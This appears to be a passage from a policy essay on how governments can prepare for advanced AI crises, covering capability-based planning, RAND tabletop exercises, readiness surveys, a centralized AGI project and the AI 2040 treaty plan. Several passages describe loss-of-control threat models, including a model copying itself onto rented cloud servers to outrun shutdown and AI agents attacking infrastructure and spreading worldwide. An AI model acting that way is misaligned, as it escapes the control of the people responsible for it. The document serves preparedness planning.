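- Owner: which official answers for the result?
- Date: when must the capability work, as opposed to when must planning begin?
- Result: what could an outsider check?

The order on the AI National Security Strategic Reserve makes the federal personnel office clearly responsible for it, but sets no date for a working reserve and no result that analysts can check. A stronger order would have asked for 200 reservists with active clearances by a set date, and for 20 of them to report within 72 hours in an unannounced drill.

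A plan usually needs a good answer to all six questions. If each answer had an independent 80% chance of being right, all six would be right only about a quarter of the time.

### Planning around capabilities

Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. Mengesha and colleagues think this works badly for AI because experts disagree widely about what will happen and when. Preparations can also fall short when the ranking is good. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

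Capability-based planning, which defence and emergency planners already use, starts from the response. Planners imagine many different crises, list what the government would have to do in each, and look for abilities that would help in several. Nobody has to decide which crisis is most likely. The AI version has four steps:

1. Collect varied scenarios. The researchers chose four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They ended up with 28 or 29 (the paper gives both numbers).
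2. List capabilities. Each pairs an action with a target, so "contain" and "deployment" together mean that the government can stop people from using a model. There are 65 of these.
3. Rate every capability in every scenario. Raters ask whether the crisis calls for it, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score how much it would help and how much harm it would do to others.
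4. Choose a rule for setting priorities, such as favouring whatever helps in the most scenarios, or whatever is indispensable in the worst ones.

The first step deliberately includes varied scenarios to avoid repeating an old mistake. Twelve of the 15 scenarios used to draw up an American list of emergency capabilities were about terrorism, which skewed the list towards terrorist threats.

One of the paper's examples is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. A government would clearly need the power to cut off those computers. If it had never arranged this with cloud companies, it would probably need days to find the right contacts and legal authority, while the model might move again within hours. The raters would therefore mark the capability as one to prepare in advance. They would also have to consider the harm to any hospital or bank that used the same computers.

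In a first trial, two capabilities ranked highest under nearly every rule: mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries. The exception was a rule that counted only steps able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while the ability to contain a model's deployment met it in 32%. Coordination seems useful almost everywhere but is rarely enough to end a crisis.

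Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend that governments name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check which working relationships they already have with developers, suppliers and allied regulators. Both steps require few resources, and a government could take them before deciding how much risk to accept. Britain could start with its own emergency planning. Its 2026 assessment covered all 23 of its national response capabilities, but no body is responsible for working out what AI crises would require across departments.

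In the trial, loss-of-control scenarios looked the hardest to handle. Some required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of the 12, so a government with only 11 of them might fail almost as badly as one with none. The gaps were smaller for biological and cyber crises because existing institutions could improvise more of the response.

These results come from a very small trial in which the research team itself rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Two ratings can't show whether experts in general would agree, and the ranking could change once someone rates the other 52. Pairing all 65 capabilities with the 28 scenarios would give 1,820 pairs, requiring up to 9,100 separate judgements from each rater. The team also tried language models as raters, but says that researchers must first check them against human experts.

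The method also assumes a generally competent government, so analysts cannot use it to tell whether a particular country has the people or powers a plan requires. Nor can they use it to work out when to start preparing.

### Five British futures for 2030

Mengesha and colleagues checked their crises against the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes five ways AI might develop by the end of the decade: Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The report states that it is not government policy. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, officials hope departments will use the scenarios as "a shared baseline", so that one ministry does not plan for rapid change while another assumes hardly any.

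For example, a department that wanted to hire 300 people to check AI-assisted benefit decisions could ask whether it would still need them in each of the five futures. If it would need them in every future except Take-Off, it could hire them now and plan how to retrain them later.

Every crisis in the researchers' collection could happen in at least two of the five futures, which is a fairly weak requirement. Most of them could not happen in Slow Burn, and the collection fits Take-Off best. A minister who expects Slow Burn would therefore have little reason to accept the resulting list of needs.

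### What exercises reveal

In a tabletop exercise, players respond to an invented crisis as if it were happening. RAND runs a series called "Day After AGI", whose games last two hours and need no preparation. By October 2025 RAND had run 52 games based on nine scenarios, according to Girven, who works on the series. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports a total in the hundreds.

The best-documented game is about a robot insurgency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, in which a total of 50 players acted as the president's top national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including several who had held very senior posts, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

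In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack without human direction. The agents are spreading around the world and taking over factories.

The players first failed to work out who or what was responsible, and this affected every later decision. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had attacked, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if an AI had escaped, and they could hardly do both. They then found they had no good way to shut down only the infected machines, and did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they needed to organise a response.

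The game shows how much the advice depended on the attacker's identity. It does not prove that the United States would fail to identify a real attacker, because the designers deliberately withheld the answer. The players' requests also need separate checking. Several players wanted emergency switches in robots and vehicles, but an attacker might learn to use them. Smith and colleagues plan to run the game again and may give players some of the missing capabilities. If players who can quickly identify the attacker still make poor decisions, the government may need to spend its money on something else.

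Other games in the series revealed different needs. In Predd, Chessen and Smith's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (2025), players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed the first country to build it would gain a major advantage wanted to bypass normal government procedures. In Shenk, Chessen and colleagues' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), a biological crisis led to proposals for better disease surveillance and early warning. A government that planned from a single game would probably neglect the needs revealed by the others.

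Canada held a similar exercise in spring 2025, when the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, and the think tank CIGI co-hosted a day of AI scenarios. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls its findings preliminary but urges governments to start work on the most challenging scenarios immediately.

The US Army held a half-day tabletop exercise at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026 with military leaders and 14 senior cybersecurity executives from technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (U.S. Army, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, 2026). In the scenario, an enemy in a future Indo-Pacific crisis used AI to attack Army networks faster than human defenders could react. Players had to find existing AI tools that would help, and ways to protect a mixture of old and new networks.

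In its account, the Army does not say which defences failed first. The head of Army Cyber Command left with 19 points to work on, none of which was a specific product. That is mildly reassuring, because the players' companies sell such products and had an interest in recommending them. The Army intended to start pilots within 30 to 90 days. If it counted from the exercise, the last pilot should have started by 26 July, so a list of the pilots and their results would show whether the discussion changed anything.

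### Scoring countries and surveying officials

Unlike an exercise, which tests one group on one day, readiness frameworks try to cover whole countries. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators across six dimensions. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation, but worse on technical safety and evaluation, on verifying that developers comply, and on accountability.

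Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The same was true of controls on how AI is deployed and what it has permission to do. These results are consistent with RAND's games, in which players also lacked ways to learn what had happened and to stop it.

The assessment leaves out military AI and relies on public information up to 31 August 2026, so it could give a country credit for a well-written policy that nobody follows and miss secret arrangements such as the American framework for testing models. The World Internet Conference says the results are not a ranking. They are most useful for finding gaps that many countries share.

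Surveys measure what the people who would carry out a plan believe. For the September 2026 survey on loss of control, reported in *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) sent 350 invitations and got 111 completed responses between 30 April and 15 July. Of these respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, and this group typically had ten years' experience.

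Respondents estimated the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75% and clustered towards the two ends, so few respondents held the median view. "Outside human control" can also cover very different events, from an agent that escapes from a test for an afternoon to one that nobody can ever stop.

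The sample limits what anyone can conclude from these numbers. The researchers recruited people through their own professional networks and participants' suggestions, and more than 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, supported the project.

Even so, 87% of those who answered put the chance at 10% or more. If all 111 answered, that is about 97 people. Then even on the extreme assumption that everyone else invited would have given a lower figure, 28% of all those invited would put the chance at 10% or more.

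Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 61% of survey respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. This result should be read with care, because only 56 people gave usable answers about both the risk they expected and the risk they would accept, and 16% of them chose the same range for both. That leaves 45%, or about 25 people, who clearly thought the risk was too high.

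The answers about warning signs may be more useful to planners. Respondents split 39% to 39% on whether reliable signs would appear before an AGI-like system. A plan that starts only after a clear warning therefore depends on a signal that many of these practitioners do not expect.

### A 30-day test, started early and late

Starting late causes serious problems even for a small task. For example, a team of six might have to test a new model during the 30 days of government access that Executive Order 14409 allows. The clearance time below is the 2026 average for industry applicants, and the other figures are illustrative assumptions.

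| Need | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared staff | 30 days to hire, 243 days for a Top Secret clearance | 273 days |
| Secure computers | 90 days to buy and install, 180 days for security approval | 270 days |
| Access to the model | 60 days to negotiate with the developer | 60 days |

These three steps would take 603 days if done one after another. If the agency starts them all at once, it has everything after 273 days. The team then rehearses for 14 days on the new computers, so it is ready on day 287. The test takes 20 days.

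An agency that starts preparing on 1 January 2027 is ready on 15 October. If a developer hands over a model on 1 November, the agency has results by 21 November, ten days before its access ends. If it waits until the model arrives to start preparing, it is ready on 14 August 2028 and has results on 3 September, nine months after its access ends.

Emergency measures help less than one might expect. Borrowing staff who already have clearances saves only three days, because the computers still take 270 days to be ready. If the agency also borrows an approved laboratory, it still has to wait 60 days for the access agreement. Even if that agreement is already signed, rehearsal (14 days) and testing (20 days) take 34 days in total, so the team has to rehearse before the model arrives.

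Averages also make the early start look safer than it is. If each of the six recruits has an even chance of getting a clearance within 243 days, the chance that all six do is one in 64. The agency would have to sponsor 17 candidates to have more than a 90% chance of at least six being cleared in that time, and a general slowdown in vetting could delay all of them.

Starting early means paying for a team that may wait months for the model it was meant to test. Meanwhile, the team can test models already on the market, which would also show whether its computers and methods work.

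### A government-run AGI project

Much larger proposals need the same scrutiny, such as a US government project to build AGI or something beyond it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) bases its case for government involvement on security, arguing that frontier research is vulnerable to spying and sabotage and that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. This is a good reason to improve security, but the government could do that without taking over the research. Concentrating the work in one project would also give foreign spies a single target.

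*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how the US government could centralize AGI development more safely, without taking a position on whether it should. The most likely legal basis is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and control the supply of essential materials. By directing scarce AI chips to its own project, the government could in effect ban frontier training everywhere else. Whether courts would accept this without new legislation is disputed. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic did not settle the question, because the Pentagon only threatened to use the Act.

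The proposal is clearer about who would be in charge. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the power to approve or reject important decisions, such as training a new model or giving an existing one more permissions. Staff could call an emergency pause, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint. But a board with binding powers needs an act of Congress, which could take longer than starting the project under existing law, so the first models might be built before these checks are in place.

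Some of the results would be easy to verify. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list, and whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods) grew by a set factor. OpenAI's safety framework used a factor of two, Anthropic's four and Google DeepMind's six. If effective compute grew 64-fold, OpenAI's rule would trigger six reports, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two.

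Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests copying an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, the system cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. An AI project could likewise measure how long its own warnings take to arrive.

The citizenship rule for clearances would make staffing a serious problem. The instruction to stay willing to stop would also be difficult to follow, because a government that had spent billions of dollars to reach AGI before China would find it very hard to accept its own board's advice to pause. Several of the safeguards, including protected ways for staff to object, would be just as useful in a private company, and companies need not wait for a national project to adopt them.

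### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), a plan to slow the AI race. It describes a 2029 deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. In the plan, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

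Larsen and colleagues test policies with what they call "scenario scrutiny". They argue that anyone who proposes a policy should write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds, because this makes gaps and side effects hard to ignore. They present Plan A as such a story and stress that it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

Plan A is most specific about checking compliance. *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the United States and China would each move their AI chips to licensed data centres, where the other's auditors could inspect them. Auditors in chip factories would follow new chips to the same sites. The United States could then be confident about at least 98.5% of China's chips. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. If it takes two, work would have to begin by January 2027 for a deal at the start of 2029.

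A country could still hide some chips. According to a reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal, and would struggle to stay hidden. But if researchers halved the computing power they needed every year, the project could reach the laboratories' pre-deal level in about five years, less than half the length of the pause, and could then keep advancing.

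The plan is much vaguer about who is responsible for decisions. In a reply posted with *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the plan's authors says they chose to leave most of the international regulation open. Beyond public research and the ability to destroy each other's computers, governments would "muddle through" case by case. This leaves room for negotiation, but also leaves unclear who would decide whether a suspicious data centre had broken the deal.

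The biggest doubt is whether the plan is politically feasible. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the plan's own authors give it only a 3–15% chance of happening, and give the deal about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 2–8% chance that the deal happens and stays largely intact for a decade. Friedman objects that a story meant to test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy needs.

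That objection holds for the treaty, and scenario scrutiny does little to answer it, because the scenario assumes from the start that both governments are willing to agree. The objection matters less for parts of the plan that could stand alone. Tools for monitoring data centres, for example, would be useful for a narrower agreement, and governments can fund research on them without believing that Plan A will happen.

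### The sceptics' case

Sceptics think governments may be preparing for the wrong thing. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for treating AI as a "normal technology" whose effects spread over decades, as organisations learn to use it. On this view, a powerful model in a laboratory changes little until offices, courts and armies reorganise their work around it. Xavier reaches a similar conclusion about public agencies, and warns that a high benchmark score does not prove a model will be reliable in an institution.

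Others object to the idea of AGI itself. One respondent to the national security survey wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Others suspected companies of adjusting the definitions to attract investment.

Slow adoption is a strong argument against drastic plans for the civil service. It is a weaker argument about security, because OpenAI had not yet released one of the models that broke into Hugging Face. Definitions are also a real problem, but officials can avoid much of it by planning for particular abilities, such as breaking into a hospital's network.

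The usual reply to sceptics is that many preparations are useful whenever AGI arrives, or if it never does. Another survey respondent thought the government could improve its national security capabilities without judging how likely AGI is. Xavier similarly wants public institutions to choose arrangements that would work whether progress slows, continues or speeds up.

Capability-based planning supports this reply less than its term "no-regret" suggests. Every scenario in the collection is a crisis, so the ratings show which capabilities would help in a crisis, but not whether the money would be well spent if none occurred. A capability can also qualify as "no-regret" despite significant side effects, as long as they are not severe.

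A stricter test is whether an agency would still want the preparation if AI stopped improving tomorrow. It would still need testers with security clearances, approved computers for the models it already uses, and a current list of whom to call at each developer. It would have little use for a national AGI project or an 11-year delay to superintelligence. Forecasts still matter when deciding how much to invest. Today's models justify employing ten testers, but an agency that wants 500 has to explain what it expects to happen next.
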